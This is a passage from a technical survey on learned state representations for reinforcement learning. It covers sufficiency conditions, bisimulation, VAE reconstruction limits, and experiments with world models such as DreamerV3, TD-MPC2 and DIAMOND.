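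- A code is π\*-sufficient if it aliases two states only when the optimal policy acts the same way in both.
- A code is Q\*-sufficient if it aliases two states only when every action has the same Q-value in both.

Each definition requires its condition to hold for every reward function in a given set. Q\*-sufficiency implies π\*-sufficiency, because the optimal action is the one with the highest Q-value. The reverse is false, and a small example in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) shows why the difference matters.

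Suppose an agent takes two actions in a row. One first action gives a reward of 0 and leads to a rich state, where the agent can earn 3. The other gives a reward of 1 and leads to a poor state, where the agent can earn at most 1. The same second action is optimal in both states, so a code that merges them can represent the optimal policy, which earns 3 in total. But to an agent that learns from the merged code, both first actions appear to lead to the same state, so it learns to take the one with the higher immediate reward and earns only 2 in total.

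The harm depends on the learning method. Q-learning estimates Q-values from experience. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarize proofs that it converges to the optimal policy if the code preserves the optimal Q-values, but can settle on a worse policy if the code preserves only the optimal action. They add that policy search, which looks for a good policy directly, may still work in the second case. Ha and Schmidhuber used policy search to find their controller's weights, so their car could in principle have used a code that would have led Q-learning to a worse policy. Even Q\*-sufficiency guarantees only that learning will eventually succeed, which may take impractically long.

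These definitions are all-or-nothing, which makes them awkward for a VAE. The earlier encoder whose mean barely moves when a marker appears doesn't alias the cases with and without the marker, even though its samples hardly distinguish them. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) offers a graded measure. Its information gap is the lowest average loss that any decision rule can reach from the code, minus the lowest that any rule can reach from the full state. The paper adds one term for the loss from restricting the rules and another for the loss from fitting them imperfectly. For the car in *World Models*, any loss from using only linear controllers would belong to the restriction term, and any loss from the missing road tiles would belong to the information gap.

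Li and Shen also show that checking merged states in pairs can miss a conflict. Their controller decides whether a language model should ask for clarification, decline or assist. Suppose asking and assisting are both optimal in one state, asking and declining in another, and declining and assisting in a third. Any two of the states share an optimal choice, but no choice is optimal in all three.

### Which training objectives guarantee sufficiency

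Rakelly and colleagues asked whether common training objectives guarantee a Q\*-sufficient code. They call an objective sufficient only if every code that maximizes it is sufficient. Their analysis assumes perfect optimization, data that cover every state, and an encoder whose input contains the whole state, so any failure is due to the objective.

Training a code so that the current code and action predict the next code maximizes $I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t)$. Rakelly and colleagues prove that this objective is sufficient for every reward function that depends on the state. By the data-processing inequality, the objective can't exceed the information that the full state and action carry about the next full state. A code that reaches this maximum must be sufficient, together with the action, for predicting the next state. Since later rewards depend on the present only through the next state, the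 code is sufficient for predicting them too. The guarantee can fail if the reward also depends on the action.

Maximizing the mutual information between successive codes favors codes that are varied as well as predictable. Minimizing the error in predicting the next code is not enough, since a code that never changes is perfectly predictable. The drawback of maximizing mutual information is that the code has to keep everything predictable, whether or not it matters. This includes a cloud that drifts steadily across the sky, though the code can drop noise that is independent from frame to frame.

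**Predicting the next code without the action.** Many methods maximize $I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t)$, which Rakelly and colleagues prove is not sufficient for control. Their counterexample has four states, which Rakelly (2022) retells as a car trip in *Which mutual information representation learning objectives are sufficient for control?* From the start, a left turn leads to junction A and a right turn leads to junction B. Turning right at A or left at B leads to the destination, and the wrong turn at either junction leads back to the start. The next trip again begins with a turn toward A or B.

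In the training data, the car turns left and right equally often, so it spends a quarter of its time in each of the four places. If a code separates all four, the next code has an entropy of 2 bits, and knowing the current code leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Merging A and B lowers the entropy of the next code to 1.5 bits. Knowing the current code then leaves 1 bit of uncertainty at the merged junction and none elsewhere, or 0.5 bits on average, so the mutual information is again 1 bit and both codes score the same under the objective. Including the action raises the full code's score to 2 bits but leaves the merged code's at 1 bit.

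An agent with the merged code can't tell whether to turn left or right at the junction. Rakelly and colleagues computed a policy from this code by value iteration, a standard planning method. The policy earned 0.5, compared with 1.0 for the optimal policy. Part of this loss comes from the planning method. A car would arrive every time if it always turned left first and then right at the merged junction. Value iteration doesn't find this plan because it averages over A and B, and on average both turns look equally good.

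**Identifying the action from the codes before and after it.** This objective maximizes $I(A_t; Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t)$. It lets the code drop whatever the agent can't influence, which is appealing, but rewards may depend on what is dropped. In Rakelly's example, a car approaches a traffic light and can stop or go. A code that omits the light's color still maximizes the objective, because the car's movement reveals which action it took. Requiring the code to predict the immediate reward as well doesn't help, because the two merged states have the same immediate reward and differ only in what follows. In the four-state version, this code also earned 0.5 instead of 1.0.

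To see whether such failures occur with images, Rakelly and colleagues used a video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 steps of random play, froze them, and trained agents on the codes. The paddle doesn't control the fruit, so a code that only identifies actions may omit the fruit. In a second version, the paddle has a gripper that must be open to catch the fruit. A single action sets the gripper, so its current position doesn't help predict its next one, and a code trained without the action may omit the gripper. They then trained networks to recover information about the fruit and gripper from the codes, with and without colored circles in the background.

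| Fact to recover | What the code had to predict | Error, plain background | Error, colored circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit position | Next code, given the action | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Fruit position | Action only | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Gripper open or closed | Next code, given the action | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Gripper open or closed | Next code, without the action | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The agents whose codes omitted the fruit or gripper also scored worse. This pattern fits the theory, but two details limit what it shows. First, Rakelly and colleagues added a penalty that removed extra information from the action-only code, so the result for that code shows what the objective allows a code to omit. Ordinary training might have kept more. Second, even under the objective that guarantees sufficiency, the error for the gripper was 0.30, compared with about 0.5 for chance, so the guarantee for perfectly optimized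 codes does not fully hold for trained ones.

### What reconstruction error guarantees

Rakelly and colleagues conjectured, without analyzing VAEs, that a VAE with zero distortion would be sufficient and that other solutions to the ELBO need not be. If the decoder can rebuild the frame exactly from the code, the frame adds no information to the code, so $I(Y;X \mid Z) = 0$ for every target $Y$. The code is therefore sufficient for anything visible in the frame. It still lacks whatever the frame lacks, such as velocity, and the information it does contain may be hard for a small controller to use.

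An average error that is merely small gives no such guarantee. For example, a 64 × 64 color frame has 12,288 values between 0 and 1, and might include a 2 × 2 pixel traffic light that is pure red or pure green equally often. If a code loses the light's color but preserves everything else exactly, the decoder minimizes its expected squared error by making the light halfway between red and green. The squared error is then 0.5 per pixel, or 2 for the whole light, which averages to 0.00016 over the frame. If another code keeps the color but every value in the reconstruction is off by 0.02, the average squared error is 0.0004, about two and a half times as large.

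The first code has lower reconstruction error, but a car that uses it can only guess whether to stop. The second code contains the information the car needs. If the light appears in only one frame in a hundred, losing its color adds less than two millionths to the average error over the dataset. No error threshold above zero guarantees that a code keeps what every task needs, because the light could always be smaller or appear less often.

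A low enough error rules out some losses. In the example where every frame shows the light, a code that carries no information about the color can't have an average error below 0.00016, so a lower error would prove that some information about the color survived. This argument requires knowing which pixels matter and how often they appear.

Averaging Q-value errors can hide the same problem. Rakelly and colleagues also trained agents on each type of code to match the Q-values of a near-optimal agent. The average error was roughly the same for sufficient and insufficient codes, but the policies based on the insufficient codes performed worse. The researchers suspect that small errors in a few states changed what the agents did.

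### Which states a code may merge

Bisimulation is a rule for deciding which differences between states a code can ignore. It sorts the states into groups, and two states $s$ and $s'$ may share a group only if, for every action $a$ and every group $C$,

$$R(s,a) = R(s',a) \quad\text{and}\quad P(C \mid s,a) = P(C \mid s',a)$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward and $P(C \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state belongs to group $C$. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) explains that bisimilar states have, for each action, the same immediate reward and the same probability of moving to each group.

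The definition is circular because it defines the groups in terms of themselves, but a simple procedure finds the coarsest grouping that satisfies it. The procedure starts with all states in one group and keeps splitting groups whose members differ in their rewards or in their chances of reaching the other groups. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) credits it to Givan, Dean and Greig.

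Suppose a car is either at a traffic light or one step before it, under a sky that is cloudy or clear. Driving on at the light earns a reward if the light is green and a penalty if it is red, and no other action has a reward or penalty. The light doesn't change color as the car approaches. The first split, by immediate reward, gives three groups: at a red light, at a green light, and one step away. The second split divides the last group by color, because driving forward leads to a different group for each color. No later split separates cloudy from clear, because clouds affect neither the rewards nor the groups that follow. The code therefore needs four groups, which take 2 bits if they are equally common. It keeps the color one step before the light, where a code that predicts only the immediate reward could discard it.

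Bisimulation preserves the Q-value of every action, so it gives a Q\*-sufficient code for the given reward. It often keeps more information than optimal behavior needs, because it merges two states only if all their actions have matching consequences, including actions an optimal agent would never take.

In continuous environments, exact equality is too strict, since a tiny difference in reward separates two states. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, use a distance between states instead:

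$$d(s,s') = \max_a \big[(1-c)\,|R(s,a) - R(s',a)| + c\,W(P_{s,a}, P_{s',a})\big]$$

The number $c$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the future. $W$ is the minimum average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one distribution over next states into the other. States at distance zero are bisimilar, and nearby states have similar optimal values. Zhang and colleagues point out that a code trained for reconstruction can't discard irrelevant details, because the decoder needs them. A later section describes how they train an encoder with $d$.

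What a code has to keep also depends on the actions available. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (Huang, Freed and Choset, 2026) applies bisimulation to skills, which are actions that last many steps. A driver who plans single turns has to know the current lane, but one whose skill is "drive to the grocery store" needs to know only roughly where in the city the car is. Huang and colleagues prove that chaining skills never requires a finer grouping of states and can allow a coarser one. In simulated navigation tasks, their planner's code had to carry less information as the skills got longer. However, whatever carries out the skill still needs to know the lane and speed.

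### When the later tasks are only partly known

Bisimulation requires a known reward, which a VAE usually lacks. In *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) studied an intermediate case, where the later tasks are unknown but all ignore certain changes to the input, such as a shift in brightness. Inputs that differ only by these changes form a class, and every task must treat the members of a class alike.

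Let $M(X)$ be a label that names the class of $X$. A code that determines $M(X)$ is sufficient for all such tasks. Conversely, naming the class is itself one of the tasks, and the hardest of them, so a code that is sufficient for all of them has to determine it. If the code may add up to $\delta$ bits to the best achievable prediction loss on any task, the minimum rate is

$$\text{Rate}(\delta) = H[M(X)] - \delta$$

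until it reaches zero. The prediction loss here is the logarithmic loss, measured in bits. For example, storing 1,000 fair coin flips takes 1,000 bits. If no task depends on their order, the number of heads is enough, and it takes about 6 bits.

Dubois and colleagues tested how the rate changes with the set of tasks. They trained a compressor similar to a VAE on handwritten digits, using three sets of changes to the images. All three sets preserved the digit's identity, but each removed more of the other information than the one before. The rate fell from 185.3 to 79.0 to 5.7 bits. With the third set, only the digit's identity mattered, and the theoretical minimum was 3.3 bits.

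Dubois and colleagues also compressed the codes of CLIP, an image encoder trained to match photographs with their captions. An image from ImageNet took about 1,350 bits, less than a thousandth of its size as a JPEG. A classifier trained on these codes was 76.3 percent accurate, against 76.5 percent with the uncompressed CLIP codes. For images of biological tissue, the same compression reduced accuracy from 84.5 to 80.9 percent. When they looked for images that shared a code but had different labels, they found no loss of information about the labels. That check is weak because almost every image gets its own code when codes are more than a thousand bits long.

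The method depends on correctly assuming what later tasks will ignore. In another experiment, Dubois and colleagues flipped images and altered their colors, which rarely changes what object a photograph shows. For a driver, though, flipping the image reverses the correct turn, and a large enough change in color turns a red light green. A code built to ignore these changes may therefore be unsafe for driving even if it is excellent for naming objects.

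The less a designer knows about the later tasks, the more the code has to keep. One bit can be enough for a single decision to stop or go. If the reward is known but the optimal policy is not, the code also has to preserve what the agent needs to compare its actions. If the reward could be any function of the state, predicting the next code from the current code and action is sufficient, but the resulting code keeps everything predictable. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that no general-purpose code can keep less. If a later task could depend on any pixel, the code has to allow exact reconstruction.

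Some designers accept a larger code so that one encoder can serve many tasks. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), for instance, omits the reward from the bisimulation distance. But without rewards, a single group containing every state satisfies the definition of bisimulation, so something else in the training has to keep the states apart.

An ordinary VAE with a limited rate discards the facts that reduce pixel error least per bit, regardless of later tasks. Relying on its code therefore also assumes that those tasks don't need the discarded facts. Dubois and colleagues warn that such losses can't be recovered if the tasks change. For example, it may be impossible to outline the objects in an image from a code that keeps only what a caption would mention. They suggest storing one original copy of the data, which for a driving agent would mean keeping its camera frames as well as their codes.

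## Motion, memory and rare events in codes learned from sequences

A photograph of a pendulum shows its angle but not which way it is swinging. If the pendulum passes the same angle moving left and then moving right, the two frames are identical, and an encoder that receives one frame at a time has to treat them alike. No training objective can prevent this aliasing, because a single frame doesn't contain the pendulum's velocity.

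*Frozen in a Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version. If a renderer draws each frame from the positions of objects alone, the code depends only on those positions and adds no information about velocity once they are known. Velocity may still correlate with position. For example, if a frictionless pendulum always starts from rest at the same height, its angle determines its speed but not its direction of motion. The proof doesn't cover frames with motion blur or a speed readout, such as the strip of indicators in Car Racing.

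A predictor that has only such a code and minimizes squared error does best by averaging the possible futures. For the pendulum, the average of a swing to the left and a swing to the right is a pendulum that hardly moves. Zhang and colleagues measured the harm in tasks where the agent had to stop at a goal. They compared a model given only the current frame's code with one also given a motion code, computed from the differences between successive codes. With the motion code, the agent finished 55 percent closer to the goal on a pendulum and 64 percent closer on CartPole, in which a moving cart carries a hinged pole. The researchers designed these tasks so that speed would matter, so the gains don't show how much missing velocity hurts in a typical task.

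### Several frames at once

The simplest remedy is to give the encoder the last few frames together. Two positions and the time between them give a velocity, and a third frame gives an acceleration.

Velocity obtained this way is less precise than position. If a code stores each position with an independent error of about 1 millimeter, the difference between two positions has an error of about 1.4 millimeters. With frames 0.02 seconds apart, that becomes a velocity error of about 7 centimeters per second. Training a VAE to rebuild the stack also does little to make it store slow motion accurately, because an object that moves less than a pixel between frames changes few pixel values, and only slightly.

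Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) point out in *LeHami* that a longer window does not guarantee that the code contains velocity. For example, an encoder that ignores the order of two frames could keep the distance an object moved but not its direction. Their model uses a fixed formula to compute a velocity-like quantity from four successive codes. But in four of five environments it was less accurate than a competing model that gave its encoder three frames and used no such formula, so computing velocity explicitly is not always better.

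### The recurrent state-space model

Stacking fixes in advance how far back the encoder can look, whereas a learned memory can carry information for longer. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced the recurrent state-space model as part of PlaNet, an agent that searches for good action sequences inside its world model. The later Dreamer agents, which train a policy on imagined sequences, kept the design. At each time step $t$, the model goes through four stages:

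1. A recurrent network updates the memory, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, from the previous memory, code and action.
2. Before the new frame arrives, a second network turns the memory into a distribution over predicted codes, $p(z_t \mid h_t)$.
3. The encoder combines the memory with the new frame $x_t$ into a corrected distribution, $q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$, and the model draws the code $z_t$ from it.
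4. The decoder rebuilds the frame from $h_t$ and $z_t$ together, and another network predicts the reward from them.

To simulate the future, the model samples codes from the predicted distribution instead of encoding frames, and feeds them back into the memory. After it receives the codes of two successive pendulum frames, the memory can hold the pendulum's velocity, which neither frame shows on its own.

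Hafner and colleagues found that planning needs both the memory and the random code. A purely random state struggles to retain information over many steps, while a purely deterministic one can't represent several possible futures, which makes the model's errors easier for a planner to exploit. In their design, all information from the frame passes through the random draw of $z_t$. The memory therefore receives the noisy sample rather than the encoder's mean, and it can recover a weakly encoded fact only if the fact lasts long enough for the noise to average out.

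The training loss for each step is

$$-\log p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big)$$

plus a loss for predicting the reward. The KL term here compares the code with the model's own prediction instead of a fixed prior, so the earlier identity for the rate holds with the memory given:

$$\text{average KL} = I(X_t; Z_t \mid h_t) + \text{mismatch}$$

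The mismatch is zero if the predictions match the average distribution of corrected codes for each memory. The KL term then measures only the information that the frame adds to the memory. If the memory already implies where the pendulum will be, encoding its position adds nothing to the KL term. Training also favors keeping velocity in the memory, because velocity improves the prediction of the next position and so lowers the next KL term.

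*Dream to Control* (Hafner et al., 2019), which introduced the first Dreamer, describes this kind of objective as an information bottleneck. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner et al., 2020) adds that the KL term encourages the model to reuse information from past steps, which helps it learn long-term dependencies. But the same term penalizes the model for encoding a fact it could not predict from past steps.

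### What a surprise costs

Suppose a frame contains a 12-pixel light. Each of its pixels is 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off. The decoder has a variance of 1, as in PlaNet and DreamerV2. At each step the light is on with probability $p$, independently of everything before.

If the code omits the light, the decoder minimizes its expected error by drawing each of the light's pixels at the average brightness, $p$. The expected squared error is then $p(1-p)$ per pixel. Multiplying by 12 pixels and dividing by twice the variance gives a distortion of $6p(1-p)$ nats. Encoding the light removes this distortion but adds the light's entropy, $-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, to the rate. The table compares the distortion with the added rate, and includes two versions in which the past does help to predict the light.

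| Behavior of the light | Distortion saved per step (nats) | Rate added per step (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| On half the time, independently at each step | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| On half the time, but switches only once in 100 steps on average | 1.5 | 0.056 |
| On once in 1,000 steps, at random | 0.0060 | 0.0079 |
| On exactly every 1,000th step, with a memory that can count | 0.0060 | 0 |

The light that is on half the time is well worth encoding. Encoding the rare, random light would increase the total loss, so the best code leaves it out. A code that records it only some of the time does no better.

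Encoding a rare light reduces distortion by about 6 nats each time the light comes on, no matter how rare it is. But the rate per occurrence is about $1 + \ln(1/p)$ nats, which grows as the light becomes rarer. The two are equal when the light comes on about once in 140 steps. Encoding a light of 24 pixels would reduce distortion by twice as much, so that light would stay in the code even if it came on once in 1,000 steps.

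The reward loss helps only a little. If the rare light also changed that step's reward by 1, and the reward variance were 1, encoding the light would save another 0.0005 nats. The total saving of 0.0065 nats is still below 0.0079. These figures describe the best solution to the training problem, and a trained network may differ from it in either direction.

### KL balancing and free bits

Another weakness of the plain loss is that the KL term, which trains the prediction to match the corrected code, also pulls the corrected code toward the prediction, even early in training when predictions are poor. To reduce this effect, DreamerV2 uses KL balancing, which makes two copies of the KL term, one that trains only the predictor, with a weight of 0.8, and one that trains only the encoder, with a weight of 0.2. DreamerV2 also multiplies the whole term by 0.1 for Atari games and by 1 for continuous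 control.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, changed the weights for DreamerV3 to 1 for the predictor and 0.1 for the encoder. They also added free bits by replacing each KL term with

$$\max(1, D_{\mathrm{KL}})$$

so that the term has no effect on training while it is below 1 nat. *VIGOR* (2026) explains that this keeps the code from becoming easy to predict but uninformative. In Dreamer, as *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) specifies, the one-nat floor applies to the sum over the whole code at each step rather than to each number separately.

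In the example, the smaller encoder weight does much more than the free bits to keep the rare light in the code. The model gives the light a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the step when it comes on has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats, far above the floor. At a weight of 0.1, this adds only about 0.7 nats to the encoder's loss. If each pixel counts as much in the image loss as before, encoding the light reduces the image loss by 6 nats, so the light stays in the code. These settings lower the threshold for encoding an event, but a threshold remains. A one-pixel light would reduce the image loss by only 0.5 nats, so the best code would still drop it.

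Hafner and colleagues chose the combination so that one setting would work in different environments. Previously, detailed 3D scenes needed a strong penalty to discard irrelevant details, while games in which single pixels can matter needed a weak one. Across 14 tasks, the KL objective contributed more to performance than any of DreamerV3's other techniques for stable training. The tests measured only scores, so they don't show which facts the codes contained.

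### Measuring what three world models keep

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, examined the codes and the predictions separately from the scores. They trained three kinds of world model:

- DreamerV3 learns by reconstructing its input and predicting rewards.
- TD-MPC2 learns to predict later codes, rewards and values, without reconstruction.
- LeWorldModel learns to predict the next code, with neither reconstruction nor rewards, and a planner is added afterwards.

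Only DreamerV3 has a VAE-like objective, so the other two models help show which problems are specific to it. The tasks were to swing up a pendulum, swing up the pole in CartPole, and bring the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target in Reacher. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained each model on each task from images and, separately, from the simulator's true state, using four random seeds for each combination. They then recorded 1,000 episodes per task, each 100 steps long, under a random policy and tested every model on them.

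To test prediction, they defined latent rollout consistency. A model encodes the start of an episode and then predicts $H$ steps ahead from the recorded actions alone, without further observations. This gives a predicted code $\hat z_H$. The encoder, which does receive the observations, gives the code $z_H$ for the same moment. For each number in the code, the score across episodes is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (z_H - \hat z_H)^2}{\sum (z_H - \bar z_H)^2}$$

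where $\bar z_H$ is the average of $z_H$. Latent rollout consistency is the average of these scores, weighted by how much each number varies. A perfect model scores 100 percent, and one that always predicts the average code scores 0. For DreamerV3, whose predictions are random, they averaged 500 predicted sequences.

This measure compares a model only with its own encoder. A model whose code omits velocity doesn't have to predict velocity, and a collapsed code may be easy to predict. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also trained probes, small nonlinear networks that estimate each state variable from the frozen code, and tested them on episodes held out from training. They report the probes' average error as a percentage of the error of a control network with the same design. The control receives the true state but trains on shuffled targets, so it can't learn which state goes with which value.

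The probe's inputs affect how to read its results. For LeWorldModel trained on images, the probe received three successive codes. For DreamerV3, it received the memory and the probabilities from which the model draws its code, rather than the sampled code that the policy uses. The probe may therefore find information that a single sample would not give the policy.

### Positions survive better than velocities

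In most conditions the position error was between 0 and 7 percent, and models trained on images did nearly as well as those trained on true states. Velocity errors ranged from 3 to 22 percent and were consistently higher for models trained on images. So the codes kept velocity, but less precisely than position.

These results also help to interpret a puzzling finding by Zhang and colleagues, who tested released LeWorldModel encoders on four benchmarks. Linear probes recovered position well but did no better than chance on velocity, even with three successive codes. Successive positions should reveal velocity, so the codes may not be the cause. One benchmark damps motion as strongly as its simulator allows, and in another, random forces change the velocity faster than the frames can capture. On CartPole, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's nonlinear probe recovered velocity from three LeWorldModel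 codes with 10 percent error. When the model used only one frame, the error was 130 percent, worse than the control.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then tested whether imprecise velocity explains the poor predictions. They trained new CartPole models whose encoders received the true velocities of the cart and pole along with the images. During testing, the models received velocities only while encoding and had to predict the rest themselves.

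| Model and input | Velocity error | Latent rollout consistency at 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, images | 9.5% | 63.8% |
| DreamerV3, images and velocities | 8.1% | 37.9% |
| DreamerV3, true state | 2.3% | 95.2% |
| TD-MPC2, three frames | 11.5% | 29.6% |
| TD-MPC2, three frames and velocities | 1.9% | 80.8% |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 1.2% | 97.4% |
| LeWorldModel, three frames | 10.2% | 96.7% |
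| LeWorldModel, three frames and velocities | 1.3% | 99.6% |
| LeWorldModel, true state | 0.7% | 100.0% |

Better velocity information removed most of TD-MPC2's gap between images and true states at 10 steps, but a gap remained over longer predictions. LeWorldModel's predictions were already consistent at 10 steps and improved slightly. Its task score rose only from 151 to 178, compared with 757 for the version trained on true states, so velocity alone does not explain its low score on this task.

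In DreamerV3, velocity hardly became easier to recover even when the encoder received it exactly, and the predictions got worse. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that this may be because the corrected code receives the velocities and the predicted code does not. The training objective could also be the cause. If the decoder has to rebuild only the image, encoding an exact velocity increases the KL term immediately but helps only through better predictions later. A DreamerV3 trained on true states has to reconstruct the velocities themselves, and its velocity error was much lower. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

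### Errors of encoding and errors of dynamics

Low latent rollout consistency can come from the encoder, the dynamics model that predicts the next code, or both. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added noise to one part at a time to show how the symptoms differ. They used CartPole with the true simulator as the planner's model, so the added noise was the only source of error.

When noise was added to the dynamics but the encoding was left exact, latent rollout consistency and reward fell together. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, so testing the code alone could not detect this failure. When noise was added to the encoding but the dynamics were left exact, latent rollout consistency collapsed, but the probes still did well and the reward could stay high. Over many steps, even exact dynamics can amplify a small error in the starting code, while a planner that receives a new observation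 at every step can keep correcting for it. A low probe error therefore doesn't prove that a code is precise enough for long predictions.

In another experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the rendered images with CartPole's five state numbers, passed through up to three layers of a fixed scrambling function. The function is invertible, so the scrambled numbers contain all the original information. LeWorldModel's latent rollout consistency and reward still fell as the number of layers rose, and its planner solved the task only with zero or one layer. The position error was about 0.5 percent with one layer and above 1.5 percent with two. The image-trained model, which also failed, had an error slightly above 1 percent.

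These differences are small, and the experiment doesn't prove that position errors caused the failures, since velocity errors and the dynamics changed too. But no information was missing from the input, so the way an observation presents the state can make both the code and its dynamics harder to learn.

### High rewards with poor predictions

TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 often earned high rewards from images even though their predictions 30 steps ahead were poor. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider repeated the test on episodes generated by each model's own controller, and both agents still earned high rewards despite low latent rollout consistency, so the random actions in the original test do not fully explain the result. In a larger TD-MPC2 model trained on the true states of 30 tasks, reward and latent rollout consistency were uncorrelated across tasks.

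TD-MPC2 can succeed because its usual controller plans only three steps ahead and then uses a learned estimate of future reward. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider planned with the dynamics model alone, without the parts that predict rewards, values and actions. A probe translated the predicted codes into physical states, and the planner compared these with the goal. With long enough plans, models trained on true states scored about 900 out of 1,000 on the pendulum and CartPole. Models trained on images scored only about 550 on the pendulum and 400 on CartPole. Both did well on Reacher, where planning one step ahead is enough.

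Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, found a similar gap in five other trained agents, including a DreamerV3. They froze each agent's world model and trained a new policy entirely inside it. In the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21, the new policies did far worse than the original agents. With a model called STORM, for example, the score fell from 18.7 to −21. DreamerV3's fell from −5.5 to −20.9. Each agent came from a single training run, but four of the five kinds of model showed the same pattern in most of 26 Atari games. (The fifth was too expensive to test on all of them.)

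Lu and colleagues suggest that a world model may need to be accurate only near the agent's current behavior, because new experience keeps correcting it. When they froze the world models partway through training while the policies kept learning, DreamerV3 and one other agent got worse, but not all agents did. An agent's score therefore gives little evidence about whether its code and dynamics would support a different policy.

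## Small objects and cluttered backgrounds

Leaving out the rare light in the last section added little to the average reconstruction error because the light seldom came on. Leaving out a small object can also add little, even if the object is in every frame. Okada and Taniguchi (2020), in *Dreaming*, called this failure object vanishing. They found that the first Dreamer, trained on simulated robot tasks, often failed to reconstruct small or thin objects in their correct positions. They explained that the pixel error from a small object is minor compared with the errors from larger objects and uninformative textures, so the encoder gets only a weak signal to represent it. This is the same effect as the linear model's variance threshold, but in a trained agent.

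Okada and Taniguchi removed the decoder. Their agent, Dreaming, uses contrastive learning, which trains it to match each code to its own frame. They compared it with Dreamer, and with a version of Dreamer that uses a simpler contrastive loss, on five tasks where object vanishing seemed critical. The scores are averages over four training runs.

| Task | Dreamer | Dreamer, plain contrastive loss | Dreaming |
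|---|---|---|---|
| Swing a ball into a cup | 698 | 609 | 925 |
| Reach a small target with a two-jointed arm | 8 | 115 | 868 |
| Turn a hinged object to a small target | 264 | 222 | 752 |
| Reach a goal with an industrial arm | 652 | 592 | 845 |
| Insert a millimeter-sized connector into a socket | 169 | 304 | 629 |

The middle column shows that removing the decoder helped on only two tasks and the scores stayed low, which suggests that the decoder was not the whole problem. Dreaming also predicts several steps ahead with a simple linear model and crops its training images at random. Without the cropping, its score on the small-target arm task fell from 868 to 11.

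Dreamer's scores on two versions of the arm task fit the diagnosis better. It scored 947 on an easier version with a larger target, but only 8 on the hard version. A smaller target is also harder to hit, so part of the drop might have happened even with a perfect code. But Dreaming's score of 868 on the hard version shows that an agent can learn it from images.

Dreaming did worse than Dreamer on three of four locomotion tasks, scoring 469 against 955 on one where a robot has to walk. In these tasks the camera follows the robot, so the checkered floor moving past shows its speed. Okada and Taniguchi trained a separate decoder to reconstruct images from Dreaming's codes for a running robot, without letting the decoder's training change the codes, and the floor pattern was missing from the reconstructions. A controller can therefore need information from a large background texture.

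### Shrinking the objects on purpose

*R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem, DMC-Subtle. It takes five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control tasks, and shrinks the objects that matter to a few pixels. The ball and its string are a twelfth of their original size, a pole is a twentieth of its original width, a movable point is a sixth of its original size, and the targets in two other tasks are a half and a third of their original sizes. If the ball's diameter shrinks twelvefold, it covers 1/144 of its original area, and the pixel error from leaving it out falls by about the same factor.

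Their agent keeps DreamerV3's recurrent model, KL weights and policy training method. It replaces the decoder with a loss that trains the memory and code to predict together the encoder's features for the frame, while keeping the predicted features from duplicating one another. On 20 ordinary control tasks, the agent performed about as well as DreamerV3. On DMC-Subtle, it did substantially better than DreamerV3 and the other agents, according to learning curves averaged over five training runs.

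This is a better test than a single comparison on a hard task, because the two objectives perform similarly when the objects are large and differently when they are small. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the DreamerV3 results come from its original implementation and the new agent runs on a reimplementation. Morihira and colleagues also covered parts of the image and measured how much the policy's output changed. On the shrunken arm task, their policy responded mainly to the target, while the other policies' responses were spread more widely across the image. This measures only what the policy uses, so DreamerV3's latent code could still contain the target in a form its policy had not learned to use.

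Randomly shifting the training images, which is similar to the cropping that Dreaming depended on, made the new agent perform worse on DMC-Subtle. Morihira and colleagues suggest that such changes can distort or remove tiny objects. Whether distorting the images helps an encoder find small objects therefore depends on the loss and on how small the objects are.

### Enemies that turn into rewards

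A code can also show that an object is present but misrepresent what it is. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) compares two world models on Atari games. The older one, IRIS, turns each 64 × 64 frame into tokens from a learned vocabulary and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. The newer one, DIAMOND, has no latent code and uses a diffusion model to generate the next frame directly from recent frames and actions.

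Alonso and colleagues trained IRIS and DIAMOND on the same 100,000 frames of expert play per game and compared the sequences they generated. In IRIS's Asterix sequence, an enemy became a reward in the next frame, then an enemy again, then a reward. The bricks and score in Breakout also changed inconsistently, as did the small blue dots that earn points in Road Runner. DIAMOND's sequences had none of these faults. The errors affected only a few pixels, but an agent trained on such sequences can't reliably learn what to chase and what to avoid.

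They also trained DIAMOND agents from scratch on 26 games, with five runs per game. Each run used 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play. The table compares some of the results with published scores for IRIS.

| Game | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 853.6 | 3,698.5 |
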